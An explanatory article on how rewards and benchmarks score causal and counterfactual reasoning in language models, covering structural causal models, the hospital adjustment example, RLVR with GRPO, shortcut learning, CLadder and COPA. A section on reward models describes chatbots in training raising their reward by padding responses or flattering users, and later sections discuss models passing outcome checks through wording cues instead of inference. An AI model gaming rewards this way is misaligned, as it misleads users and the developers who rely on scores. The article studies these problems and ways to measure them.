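# Rewards for causal and counterfactual reasoning in language models: do they measure reasoning or surface patterns?

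## Causal questions, and how an answer becomes a reward

Causal reasoning is working out what causes what, such as whether a drug cures an illness, what a price rise would do to sales, or whether a patient who recovered would have recovered anyway. Researchers use such questions to test large language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer in text), and some now train models on them too. Both uses need a scoring rule, which turns an answer into a number. The average of these numbers over a test set is a benchmark score, while a number fed back into training is a reward. People disagree about whether a high number is evidence of causal reasoning or only of skill with familiar wording, and understanding that disagreement requires knowing what makes an answer to a causal question correct.

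### Structural causal models and their graphs

Test-writers often compute their correct answers from a structural causal model, a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the mid-1990s. It consists of some variables, a function for each variable that sets its value from its direct causes and a noise term, and a probability distribution over the noise terms. In symbols, variable $v_i$ gets its value by

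$$v_i := f_i(\mathrm{pa}(v_i), u_i)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}(v_i)$, the "parents", are the direct causes and $u_i$ is the noise, which stands for everything relevant that the modeller has left out. The sign := is an assignment, as in a computer program, and it runs one way only. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, illustrates this with a disease and a symptom. If the symptom equals some multiple of the disease plus other factors, algebra allows anyone to rearrange the equation and put the disease on the left, but suppressing the symptom still won't cure the disease. Pearl also assumes that each function keeps working when somebody interferes with another one. Without that assumption, knowing how a system normally runs would be no guide to what happens when somebody steps in.

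A causal graph has a dot for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Leaving out an arrow from X to Y is a stronger assumption than including one, because it rules out any direct effect, while including it allows for some effect, possibly tiny.

Most of the difficulty in reading such graphs comes from a few small patterns. In a chain, A → B → C, A affects C through B, so an analyst who compares only cases with the same B will miss the effect.

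A confounder Z is a common cause of two variables X and Y (X ← Z → Y), and it makes them move together even if neither affects the other. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that countries that eat more chocolate per head have more Nobel laureates, with a correlation of 0.79. National wealth is a plausible cause of both. The correlation fits both of the structural causal models in the paper, one in which chocolate produces laureates and another in which a hidden common cause produces both.

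A collider is a common effect, X → C ← Y, and adjusting for it has the opposite effect from adjusting for a confounder. Two unrelated causes can become associated when someone looks only at cases with a particular value of C. Pearl's illustration is a pair of independent coin tosses. Among the cases where at least one coin came up tails, a head on the first guarantees a tail on the second. So "control for everything you have measured" is bad advice, because the measured variables may include colliders.

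### Seeing and doing: a worked example

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severe cases (Z = 1) and half mild (Z = 0). Doctors give a treatment (X = 1) to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Recovery (Y = 1) depends on both severity and treatment.

| | Treated | of whom recover | Untreated | of whom recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (0.40) | 100 | 20 (0.20) |
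| Mild | 100 | 90 (0.90) | 400 | 320 (0.80) |
| All | 500 | 250 (0.50) | 500 | 340 (0.68) |

The treatment helps both severe and mild patients, yet treated patients recover less often overall than untreated patients. Severity is a confounder here because doctors give the treatment mostly to severe patients, who are less likely to recover either way.

*The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) sorts causal questions into levels. The lowest level is association, which covers questions about what is likely given what one sees. The answers are written $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of Y given X. In the last row of the table, they are 0.50 for a treated patient and 0.68 for an untreated one. Both are correct, and an insurer who knows only whether a patient got the treatment should use them, but a doctor deciding whether to treat should not.

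The doctor has an intervention question, which is about what follows if somebody sets X to a value. Pearl writes this $P(Y \mid do(X))$. The operator *do* means: delete the function that normally determines X, put a constant in its place, and leave the rest of the model as it was. In the hospital this removes the arrow from severity to treatment. If everyone gets the treatment, severe cases make up half of the treated group, where before they made up 80% of it. The adjustment formula puts this into numbers:

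$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y=1 \mid X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

Treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65. Treating no one gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.50. The treatment therefore raises recovery by 15 percentage points, although recovery in the raw comparison was 18 points lower among the treated. Seeing and doing differ only in the weights. The raw figure for the treated uses the same recovery rates, weighted by the severity mix among the treated: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.50.

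The formula is valid only for some choices of Z, and Pearl's back-door criterion tests whether a choice is suitable. Z qualifies if it contains no effect of X and blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow pointing into X (a "back door"). Holding the middle variable of a chain or a fork fixed blocks a path. A collider already blocks its path unless the analyst holds it or one of its effects fixed. Severity meets both conditions for Z. If the hospital had not recorded it, no amount of data on treatment and recovery alone would have given the 0.65.

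That last point is the reason for speaking of levels. Pearl argues that no amount of passive observation can, in general, answer an intervention question without causal assumptions. But test-writers often put the whole causal model in the prompt, which leaves only the calculation. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which gives language models complete specifications with ten yes/no variables each, points out that this makes association questions harder than intervention questions, reversing the usual order. In the hospital example, the intervention calculation uses the severity rate of 0.5 as the problem states it, while the association calculation needs an extra step to infer from the patient's treatment that there is an 80% chance the case is severe. A question's place in the hierarchy is thus a poor guide to how hard it is for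 a model that has all the numbers.

### What would have happened otherwise

Counterfactual questions are about a particular case whose outcome is already known. For example, if a severely ill patient got the treatment and recovered, would she have recovered without it? The probability that she would have is $P(Y_{X=0}=1 \mid X=1, Y=1, Z=1)$, where $Y_{X=0}$ is the value Y would have had if X had been 0.

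The table is consistent with any answer from 0 to 0.5. Among severe patients, 40% recover with treatment and 20% without. If the 20% are all among the 40%, half of the patients like her would have recovered anyway, and the answer is 0.5. If the treatment instead causes 40% to recover and prevents a different 20% from recovering, the answer is 0. A randomised trial would not narrow this range, because no patient can be in both arms. Pearl similarly points out that equal death rates in both groups of a trial are compatible with a treatment that kills some people and saves as many others.

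The answer depends on the function that determines recovery, including its noise, and test-writers choose that function. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) generates its variables by drawing one random number between 0 and 1 for each case and setting the variable to 1 if the draw falls below the relevant probability. Our patient recovered with treatment, so her draw was below 0.4. It is equally likely to be above or below 0.2, so the probability that she would have recovered without treatment is 0.5. Lu and colleagues use a separate noise variable for each combination of causes. If those variables are independent, her recovery with treatment is no evidence about whether she would have recovered without it, and the answer is 0.2. Two test-writers could start from identical tables and put different numbers in their answer keys (the answers they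 count as correct), each right for its own model. A counterfactual question with a single numerical answer is therefore fair only if the prompt conveys the function as well as the probabilities.

Given the functions, the standard way to answer a counterfactual question has three steps. Abduction works out the hidden facts of the case from what one observed. Intervention (some writers say "action") replaces the function of the variable one wants to change. Prediction runs the altered model forward with the hidden facts unchanged. The University of Lübeck's lecture slides *Counterfactuals* give the example of a pupil called Joe, with encouragement X, homework H = 0.5X + U_H and exam score Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y. Joe had X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5. Abduction gives his personal noise term in the exam equation, 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. Setting his homework to 2 and running the equation again gives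 a score of 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.90. Without his noise term, one could compute only an average pupil's score with doubled homework.

### From an answer to a reward

With an answer key in hand, a program can mark answers. Lu and colleagues compute theirs by exact calculation from the causal model and then score each response y like this:

$$r(y) = 0.8\, r_{\text{ans}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{format}}$$

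The first term is 1 if the model's final probabilities match the answer key after rounding to two decimal places, and 0 otherwise. The second term scores the format, with half given if the program can find an answer in the text and half if the answer has the right number of entries. A correct, well-formatted answer earns 1, a wrong but well-formatted answer earns 0.2, and gibberish earns nothing.

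Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on such scores. "Verifiable" means only that a program can mark the answers. The model writes several answers to the same question, with some randomness so that they differ, and the program scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring answers more probable and the lower-scoring ones less so, and repeats this with the next batch of questions.

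A common algorithm for the adjustment is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). Chen and colleagues explain that PPO, an older related algorithm, trains a separate network to estimate how much better or worse a response is than expected, whereas GRPO compares each response with the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. Lu and colleagues sample 32 answers per question. If 8 are right and 24 are wrong but tidy, the average reward is 0.4, so each right answer is 0.6 above it and each wrong one is 0.2 below. Those differences determine whether the update makes each answer more or less likely, and how strongly. The incentive is capped. In Chen and colleagues' settings, a response gains nothing more from an update once the probability of a given piece of its text has risen by 28%. If all 32 answers are wrong and tidy, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing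 from that question. RLVR can therefore only strengthen what the model already does some of the time, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that their smallest models, with 3 billion parameters, failed to reason through the problems both before and after training.

The training update applies to the whole response, including any reasoning the model wrote, but the score depends only on the last line. Chen and colleagues say that for GRPO they need only questions and final answers, not worked solutions. This kind of reward is called an outcome reward. A process reward also depends on the written steps, so someone or something has to read them.

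The usual alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate supplied responses. Training raises the probability of the given text, word by word, without sampling or scoring the model's own responses. Lu and colleagues' main SFT models learn to give only the answer, though they also ran a variant that included reasoning. Chen and colleagues' SFT models imitate full worked solutions, which a much larger model had rewritten from symbolic form into natural prose, and their GRPO models go through a short round of SFT before training with rewards. "RLVR beat SFT" therefore means different things in the two papers. In Lu and colleagues' paper, it is partly a comparison between a model that can write out reasoning before answering and one trained to give only the answer.

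In the hospital example, when the question is what share of patients would recover if all of them got the treatment, the correct answer is 0.65. A model that reads 0.50 off the bottom row has confused observation with intervention, and it gets credit only for formatting. When the question is whether the treatment helps, the correct answer is "yes". A model that does the adjustment will answer yes, but so will a model that ignores the table and relies on the fact that treatments usually help. Both get the full outcome reward, and there is dispute over how much a correct answer then shows about a model's reasoning.

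### The other "causal reward"

The phrase "causal reward model" has a separate meaning, and searches return results for both. Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so developers collect pairs of responses, ask people which one they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Its predictions serve as the reward. People tend to prefer long and flattering responses, and the reward model learns this tendency too, so a chatbot in training can raise its reward by padding its responses.

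Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use tools from causal inference to make rewards depend less on length. Ideally, they say, a response would get the same reward if only its length were different. It is very hard to write a 50-word version of a 100-word response that differs only in length, so they instead sort responses into bins by length and penalise the reward model when its scores are distributed differently from bin to bin. They state that matching distributions are necessary for the ideal but don't guarantee it. They also apply the method to flattery, using training data in which the preferred response opens with "Yes, you are right." 80% of the time. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) has the same aim and reports scores that depend less on length and on agreement with the user. In a simulation in *Causality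 as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a hidden variable, user engagement, affects both the quality and the length of responses, so it plays the same role as severity in the hospital example.

In all of this work, "causal" describes how researchers built the scorer. The responses it scores can be recipes or cover letters, so a chatbot could score very well without ever being asked about cause and effect. A reward for causal reasoning, by contrast, scores the answer to a question about cause and effect, and the scorer can be as crude as a program that looks for the word "yes".

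## The argument that correct answers can be earned without causal inference

A program that marks yes/no answers has no information about how the model arrived at them. This is the starting point of an argument against treating its rewards as a measure of causal reasoning:

1. An outcome reward depends only on the question and the final answer.
2. Two models that give the same answers to every training question therefore get the same rewards, even if one works through the causal structure and the other goes by a wording cue (a feature of the text, such as a familiar name or phrase, that predicts the answer without any inference).
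3. So the rewards can favour inference over the cue only through questions on which the two lead to different answers.
4. If a training set has few such questions, a high reward is weak evidence of inference, and training on it does little to encourage inference.

The argument also applies to benchmark scores. If a model that uses causal inference and a model that relies on wording would both score 95%, then a score of 95% is not evidence for one method over the other. But the argument doesn't establish that any particular model relies on wording. Showing that requires evidence from questions where the two methods give different answers.

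Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the same point about mathematics and programming in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, and call the problem "observational equivalence". They had a 7-billion-parameter model write several solutions to each problem, checked the answers by program and had human raters judge the steps. Lucky guesses received about as much reward as sound solutions, and near-misses about as little as complete failures. This is expected of an outcome reward, which ignores the steps. Two process reward models, which are designed to score the steps, showed much the same pattern, and that finding is more informative.

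### Three ways to answer the hospital question

Suppose three models are given the hospital table and asked, "Does the treatment help?" The adjuster adjusts for severity, gets +0.15 and answers yes. The comparer subtracts one raw recovery rate from the other, gets −0.18 and answers no. The recaller ignores the table and answers yes because treatments usually help.

A yes/no reward gives 1 to the adjuster, 1 to the recaller and 0 to the comparer. The question therefore exposes one mistake, confusing seeing with doing, but doesn't distinguish adjustment from recall. Other versions of the question separate other pairs. In the two harmful versions below, the treated and untreated recovery rates are swapped within each severity group, so the treatment lowers recovery by 15 points.

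| Version of the question | True effect | Raw difference | Adjuster | Comparer | Recaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, mostly severe patients get it | +0.15 | −0.18 | yes | no | yes |
| Helpful, doctors toss a coin | +0.15 | +0.15 | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmful, mostly severe patients get it | −0.15 | −0.48 | no | no | yes |
| Harmful, mostly mild patients get it | −0.15 | +0.18 | no | yes | yes |

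The adjuster's answer differs from the recaller's only when the treatment is harmful, and from the comparer's only when confounding is strong enough to reverse the sign of the raw difference. The comparer and the recaller disagree whenever treated patients do worse in the raw data. If doctors assign a helpful treatment by coin toss, all three models answer yes and earn the same reward.

No single yes/no question can separate all three, because it has only two possible answers. Asking for the size of the effect can separate them, since the adjuster would give +0.15, the comparer would give −0.18, and the recaller would have to make up a number. Replacing "treatment" with an invented word also works against the recaller, which then has nothing to recall. Renaming tests such as *Caliper* (2026) use this idea.

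If a test-writer used only the two versions in which the raw difference has the wrong sign, because they look the hardest, a model could get full marks by always answering the opposite of what the raw totals suggest. A set of questions rules out a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on those questions, whether or not the test-writer had thought of it.

### Causal parrots

Passive observation can't in general answer questions about interventions, so it is puzzling that a language model, which learns from a fixed body of text, ever gets them right. Zečević and colleagues propose that the text already contains the results of other people's causal inferences, which the model can recall. Temperature readings from many mountains and an encyclopedia article on how altitude affects temperature are both data about altitude and temperature, but only the article states which one affects the other.

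They make this precise with a meta structural causal model. A model $M_2$ is "meta" with respect to another model $M_1$ if the association-level distribution of $M_2$ is enough to answer intervention questions about $M_1$. In their example, $M_1$ describes chocolate consumption X and Nobel laureates Y. A fair coin toss decides whether a country is wealthy. A country has high X if it is wealthy and a second fair coin lands heads, and high Y if it is wealthy and a third lands heads. Then $P(Y=1)$ is 1/4. Among countries with high chocolate consumption it is 1/2, because all of those are wealthy. But making a country eat more chocolate doesn't change its number of laureates, so $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$ is still 1/4.

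The second model, $M_2$, has one variable, whose value is the causal graph of $M_1$. The graph has no arrow from X to Y, so anyone who observes it can conclude that the intervention leaves the probability at 1/4. Observing $M_2$ is therefore enough to answer a question about an intervention in $M_1$. Zečević and colleagues think a language model's training text plays the role of $M_2$.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training data and stating it was the best answer under the training objective. To prove this, they would have to identify the meta model that generated the text, show that the causal facts minimise the training error, and show that language models do give those facts as answers. They consider the first two steps infeasible or extremely difficult to check, so their experiments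 test only whether models give the facts.

The experiments used models that are now several generations old. The researchers asked 20 questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 45% right, the German model Luminous 50% and Meta's OPT 20%, while always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got all of them right, but an earlier version of the questions was online before GPT-4 was trained. When the researchers asked about every pair of variables in six known causal graphs, the answers were noisy, and GPT-3's changed considerably with the phrasing of the question.

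I̶t is hard to get from these results to the conjecture.

A reciting model and a reasoning model would both answer questions about well-known facts correctly, so the argument from equal rewards applies to this evidence too. One result even suggests inference, because GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about two-step causal chains between things with invented names (Quab, Blaong and Wahrg), which it could not have done by reciting known facts about them. Even if the model learned the general pattern of such chains from text, applying it to new names is close to making a valid inference. Zečević and colleagues say that they can't give a definitive answer, which is much more cautious than their title's claim that language models "are not causal".

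Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, tested the role of memory more directly, using two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo and BLOOM, whose training texts are public. They counted how often each causal claim appeared in those texts. "Smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times in OLMo's corpus, and the reverse claim 99 times. Both models did better on relations that their corpora mention more often. These relations might be easier for other reasons, so the researchers also invented 100 relations between nonexistent things and inserted each into training documents between 0 and 1,000 times. Accuracy rose with the number of insertions. This is good evidence that repetition produces correct causal answers, though it leaves open whether models can also reach them by inference.

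Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, trained Meta's Llama 2 on statements about numbered fictional events, such as that one event preceded another, and then tested whether it could tell which event caused which. If the cause always came first in the training sentences, the model chose the right causal relation 93% of the time when the test sentence also put the cause first, and 2% of the time when it put the effect first. If the effect always came first in training, the figures were 0% and 100%. The model had learned the order in which the events were named. Mixing up that order in the training sentences removed the habit, but the model then tended to treat whatever happened earlier as the cause. These tests relied on facts learned during training, so they don't show how well a model would reason about a table in its prompt.

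### What recalled knowledge is good for

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, took a much more favourable view of such models. According to Joshi and colleagues, GPT-4 beat all existing methods on a range of causal benchmarks in that study. One of the datasets, the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, has 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, and the task is to say which is the cause. Statistical methods work from measurements, whereas a language model can answer from the variables' names alone.

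Kıcıman and colleagues also tested for memorisation and, according to Feng and colleagues, found that GPT-4 could reconstruct 61% of the rest of the Tübingen table after being shown part of it. Zečević and colleagues consider the high scores compatible with their conjecture, and add that the dataset's creators don't guarantee that every answer is right.

Memorised answers may still be worth having. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author, Amit Sharma, with the Kıcıman paper, argues that they can save scientists time. Most scientific studies combine familiar variables with new ones, and a model that has only memorised the literature can fill in the causal arrows between the familiar ones. *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (2022), a forerunner of the parrots paper, similarly grants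 that the difference between knowing and understanding seems irrelevant to a task that requires no generalisation.

Srivastava and colleagues also measured how well a model can do from memory. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when a method finds all the true arrows and no false ones. A method that relies on a language model scored 0.93 on Asia, a small medical graph from a widely used collection, and 0.54 on a graph about Alzheimer's disease that experts published more recently. Some of the drop may be because the Alzheimer's graph is harder, since the experts behind it disagreed a great deal. When they used the language model's graph as a starting point for a statistical method that works from data, the Alzheimer's score rose to 0.67, higher than either method achieved alone.

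Recalled causal knowledge can be a legitimate part of an inference. In the hospital example, adjusting for severity is justified only if you know that it affects both treatment and recovery, which you can't learn from the table alone. The adjuster uses this knowledge to choose a calculation, so the answer still depends on the numbers. The recaller answers from the knowledge that the treatment generally works, without deriving what it does in this hospital. Both can answer "yes" when the treatment helps, but if the numbers change so that it is harmful, only the adjuster's answer changes.

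People also lean on familiar patterns when they judge causes. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. People were right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For example, they did well when a pot of soup was on the stove and somebody turned on the stove, but many went wrong when the soup was on the table and so would get colder. A second group of participants tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so inattention doesn't explain the errors. Many models made similar errors. The strongest models were right around 90% of the time, and their errors were less like people's.

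This is a good reply to the claim that language models can't reason as people do because they match patterns, but it doesn't answer the argument from equal rewards. That argument applies just as well to an exam for medical students. If every question is about a treatment that works, the examiner won't learn which students can adjust for severity.

### Which method does training favour?

Cues are rarely perfect, and neither is inference, so in practice the two will earn somewhat different rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that the difference favours correct reasoning. Let $p$ be the probability that a response contains correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the probability that such a response ends in the correct answer, and $\beta$ the probability that a response with incorrect reasoning does. Under GRPO, the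 average advantage of a response with correct reasoning approaches

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, training makes correct reasoning more common. The paper assumes that it is, on the grounds that training on huge amounts of text has given models strong logical habits.

That is plausible when the answer is a number that incorrect reasoning will rarely produce. It is less plausible for yes/no questions about causes. Suppose all incorrect reasoning in the hospital example consists of recalling that treatments help. Then $\beta$ is 1 on questions about helpful treatments and 0 on questions about harmful ones, so over the whole training set it equals the share of questions about helpful treatments. If only 3% of the questions are about harmful treatments, and correct reasoning ends in a wrong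 answer 5% of the time through slips, then $\alpha$ is 0.95 and $\beta$ is 0.97. Leaving aside differences in $\sigma$ between questions, training would on balance favour recall. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO makes a model more likely to succeed than the model it started from, but success there means passing the check, which recall can also do.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue for the pessimistic side. They divide what is in a question into a causal feature C, which is the logical structure needed to derive the answer, and a shortcut feature S, such as a variable name or the length of a sentence. They then make two assumptions. One is that on the training questions

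$$R \perp C \mid S$$

which means that once the shortcut is known, the causal structure adds nothing to a prediction of the reward R. In the hospital example, this would hold if all the training questions were about helpful treatments. It would fail if some were about harmful treatments in the same wording. The other assumption is that the shortcut takes far fewer examples to learn than the causal structure.

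From these they conclude that outcome training allows a solution in which the model's internal representation Z is roughly a function of S alone, and that training is biased towards it. If Z is exactly a function of S, then $I(Z;C \mid S)=0$, so the representation has no information about the causal structure beyond what the shortcut carries. The substantial claim is that training reaches this solution, which they support with the premise that training favours easily learned features. But they define ease for a model that starts from random parameters, whereas reward training usually starts from a model that has already learned a great deal from text. They also say that the objective they analyse is a conceptual stand-in for the one developers use.

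Their bound concerns errors on new questions:

$$\text{error} \ge (1-\eta)\,\delta$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of the problem range where the training shortcut still works, and $\delta$ is a lower limit on the average error in the rest of the range. In the table of hospital questions, the recaller is right on two of the four versions, so $\eta$ is 0.5. If each wrong answer counts as an error of 1, its overall error rate is at least 0.5. Training on a million more questions about helpful treatments wouldn't change that rate, which is why Chen, Zhang and colleagues say more data of the same kind doesn't help.

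However, the proof assumes that the model's prediction is a function of the shortcut alone. It therefore shows how badly such a model will do, but not that outcome rewards produce one. A model that sometimes uses the causal structure can do better than the bound.

The models in Chen, Zhang and colleagues' experiment seem to be of this mixed kind. The researchers had another model rewrite 472 mathematics problems with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained with outcome rewards, scored 46% to 79% on the original problems and 22% to 44% on the altered ones. An answer to an altered problem counted only if it followed the altered rule, so a model that relied entirely on the shortcut of following the usual rules should have scored close to zero. Rewards for individual steps considerably narrowed the gap between the two sets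 of scores.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that the gap was wider for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than for the 3-billion one, and suggest that larger models may be better at memorising shortcuts. But the larger model also scored higher on the altered problems (44% against 38%). Also, all three models would have learned the usual order of operations long before any reward training. The paper doesn't report their scores from before that training, so the outcome rewards may have created the reliance on familiar rules or only failed to remove it.

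## Yes/no and multiple-choice scoring

The simplest scoring rule for a causal question gives 1 if the model's answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Under this rule, a model that guesses at random will score 50% on average on yes/no questions and 25% on questions with four options. This average is called the chance score.

Those figures assume that the model picks at random. If a model always gives the same answer, its score is the percentage of questions for which that answer is correct. In *Caliper*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the same option for every question. It scored 50.0% on a test with two options and 32.9% on a test with four, where that option was evidently correct about a third of the time. A model therefore needs to score above 33% on the second test, not just above the 25% expected from random guessing, for its score to be informative.

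### What an accuracy of 60% can show

Suppose a model solves a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest. With $m$ options, its accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

If a model guesses at random on the questions it can't solve, 55% accuracy on yes/no questions means it solves 10% of them, 60% means it solves 20%, and 65% means it solves 30%. With four options, 60% accuracy would mean it solves 47%.

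But a model may give the same answer to every question instead of solving some and guessing the others. In the hospital example, the recaller always answers that the treatment helps, so it would also score 60% if 60% of the treatments in the test were helpful. Luck also affects scores on short tests. On 100 yes/no questions, guessing by coin toss will usually score between 40% and 60%, and on 500 questions between about 46% and 54%.

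An accuracy of 55% to 65% on yes/no questions is weak evidence that a model can make causal inferences. It is stronger evidence that the model doesn't make them reliably, because a model that did would score much higher if it had room to write out the calculation.

Even a model that scores exactly 50% may not be guessing. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave three models data on a drink and its effect on health. The four cases paired each of two names, "HealthPlus" and "UltraSugar", with data showing either a benefit or a harm. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered according to the name every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet always concluded that the drink was beneficial. Each model was right in two of the four cases, so the score alone would not distinguish them from each other or from random guessing.

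Guessing also makes the training signal noisier. Suppose a model reasons correctly in one in five sampled responses and guesses in the rest. On a yes/no question, 60% of the responses will be right on average, and two thirds of those will be guesses that earn the same reward as sound reasoning. With four options, guesses make up half of the rewarded responses. Training still favours sound reasoning on average, but it needs more samples to do so reliably.

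### How CLadder makes a question

CLadder, which Jin and colleagues published in 2023, is a set of roughly 10,000 yes/no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. A program assembles each question from separate parts:

1. A causal graph with a few variables.
2. A query, such as whether setting X to 1 would make Y more likely.
3. Probabilities for the causal model, some of which the question states.
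4. A story that gives the variables English names, such as smoking, tar deposit and cancer, and turns the whole into text.
5. An answer key, which a causal inference program computes from the model and reduces to yes or no.

The calculation can be demanding. *Caliper* reproduces a question about patients who may or may not be assigned a drug. Among those not assigned it, 71% have low cholesterol and 48% have a sister. Among those assigned it, 76% have low cholesterol and 8% have a sister. The question is whether having a sister will increase the chance of low cholesterol.

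If the assignment affects cholesterol only through having a sister, and the effect of a sister is the same for everyone, one can divide the change in cholesterol by the change in sisters:

$$\frac{0.76-0.71}{0.08-0.48} = -0.125$$

One question asks whether having a sister makes low cholesterol more likely. By the question's numbers, having a sister lowers the chance by 12.5 percentage points, so the correct answer is "no". But a model that ignores the numbers and answers "no" because the effect is implausible gets the same score. Other questions are much easier. In one, an alarm rings for 66% of people who drink coffee and 42% of those who don't, and the question is whether drinking coffee makes it more likely to ring. Comparing the two percentages gives the correct answer, "yes".

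CLadder uses three kinds of story to make recall less useful. Commonsense stories use familiar relations, anti-commonsense stories put familiar things in unfamiliar relations, and nonsense stories use invented words. The public dataset has counterparts for only some of the commonsense questions, so Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025), in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*, made new versions of 1,000 of these questions. They turned "smoking causes lung cancer" into an anti-commonsense version by replacing lung cancer with an unrelated noun, such as ice cream sales, and into a nonsense version by replacing both terms with random strings, such as "xacx" and "msad". The correct answer stays the same because it depends on the graph and the numbers.

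The boundary between the kinds is not always clear. *Caliper* defines its commonsense set by the use of common English names and includes the question about sisters in it, even though common sense does not suggest that a drug assignment can change whether patients have sisters.

Yes and no answers should also be balanced, so that a model that always answers "yes" gets only 50%. They need to be balanced within each story too. If the answer to every question about smoking were "yes" and to every question about sisters "no", a model could get full marks from the names alone, even if the answers were balanced overall. CLadder's design lets a test-writer avoid this in principle by keeping the story and changing the probabilities until the answer flips.

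In *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 39 datasets and tasks. They considered CLadder perhaps the most advanced, but suspected that models could still use prior knowledge to answer some of its questions. They pointed out that a model may not follow CLadder's instruction to imagine a self-contained hypothetical world.

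### Recent scores on CLadder

The original CLadder paper reported that GPT-4 scored about 62%. Shrestha and colleagues later tested 13 models, and 11 of them beat that figure on the commonsense questions. The two best were reasoning models from January 2025, which write out long reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek R1 averaged 88.1% over the three kinds of story, and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 86.8%. On commonsense questions, R1 scored 97.3% at the association level, 86.8% at the intervention level and 81.9% at the counterfactual level. Shrestha and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised CLadder's questions and found no evidence that they had.

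*Caliper*, from June 2026, reports much lower scores, though most of its models are newer. On commonsense intervention questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 63.8% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 60.6%. Several models appear in both papers, and comparing their scores helps explain the difference. DeepSeek-V3 scored 65.0% on intervention questions in *Caliper* and 87.3% in Shrestha and colleagues' test. The figures were 59.8% and 79.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 58.4% and 63.5% for Mistral 7B.

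The most likely reason for most of this gap is that *Caliper* scored only an immediate "yes" or "no", whereas Shrestha and colleagues asked for the "yes" or "no" at the end of the response, which let the models work through the question first. Shrestha and colleagues also left out questions about which variables to adjust for, on which the smaller models in *Caliper* averaged only 53.1%, compared with 72.0% on questions about the average effect of a treatment.

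If the room for working does explain the gap, that is some evidence of inference, because a model needs working to divide one difference by another but not to recall that smoking causes cancer. A CLadder score of around 60% may then reflect how the researchers asked for the answer more than what the model can do.

Shrestha and colleagues read 100 of GPT-4o's wrong answers. The model had misunderstood the question in 42, used the wrong formula in 27, answered by intuition without calculating in 23, and taken the wrong numbers from the text in 8. They didn't examine its right answers this way, so it is unclear how many of those were also intuitive. When they had GPT-4o write code for a causal inference library and answer from the result, its accuracy rose from 82.0% to 90.8%. The library does the calculation, so success there depends on translating the story correctly into code.

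### Answer options that give away the answer: COPA

Another weakness of multiple-choice questions is that the options may contain wording cues. The classic case is COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), a set of 1,000 questions from 2011. Each question gives a premise and asks which of two alternatives is the more plausible cause or effect. For example, if the premise is that a woman hummed to herself, the possible causes may be that she was in a good mood or that she was nervous.

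*When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (Kavumba et al., 2019) looked for such cues. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its handler's involuntary movements.) The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million parameters, on the alternatives without the premises. The right answer depends on the premise, so the model should have scored 50%, but it scored 59.6%.

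They traced this to common words such as "a" and "the." In 106 of the 500 training questions, "a" appeared in only one of the two alternatives, and that alternative was correct 57.5% of the time. "The" appeared in only one alternative in 85 questions, and that alternative was wrong 61% of the time. These patterns have nothing to do with causes, and they probably arose by accident from how people wrote the alternatives.

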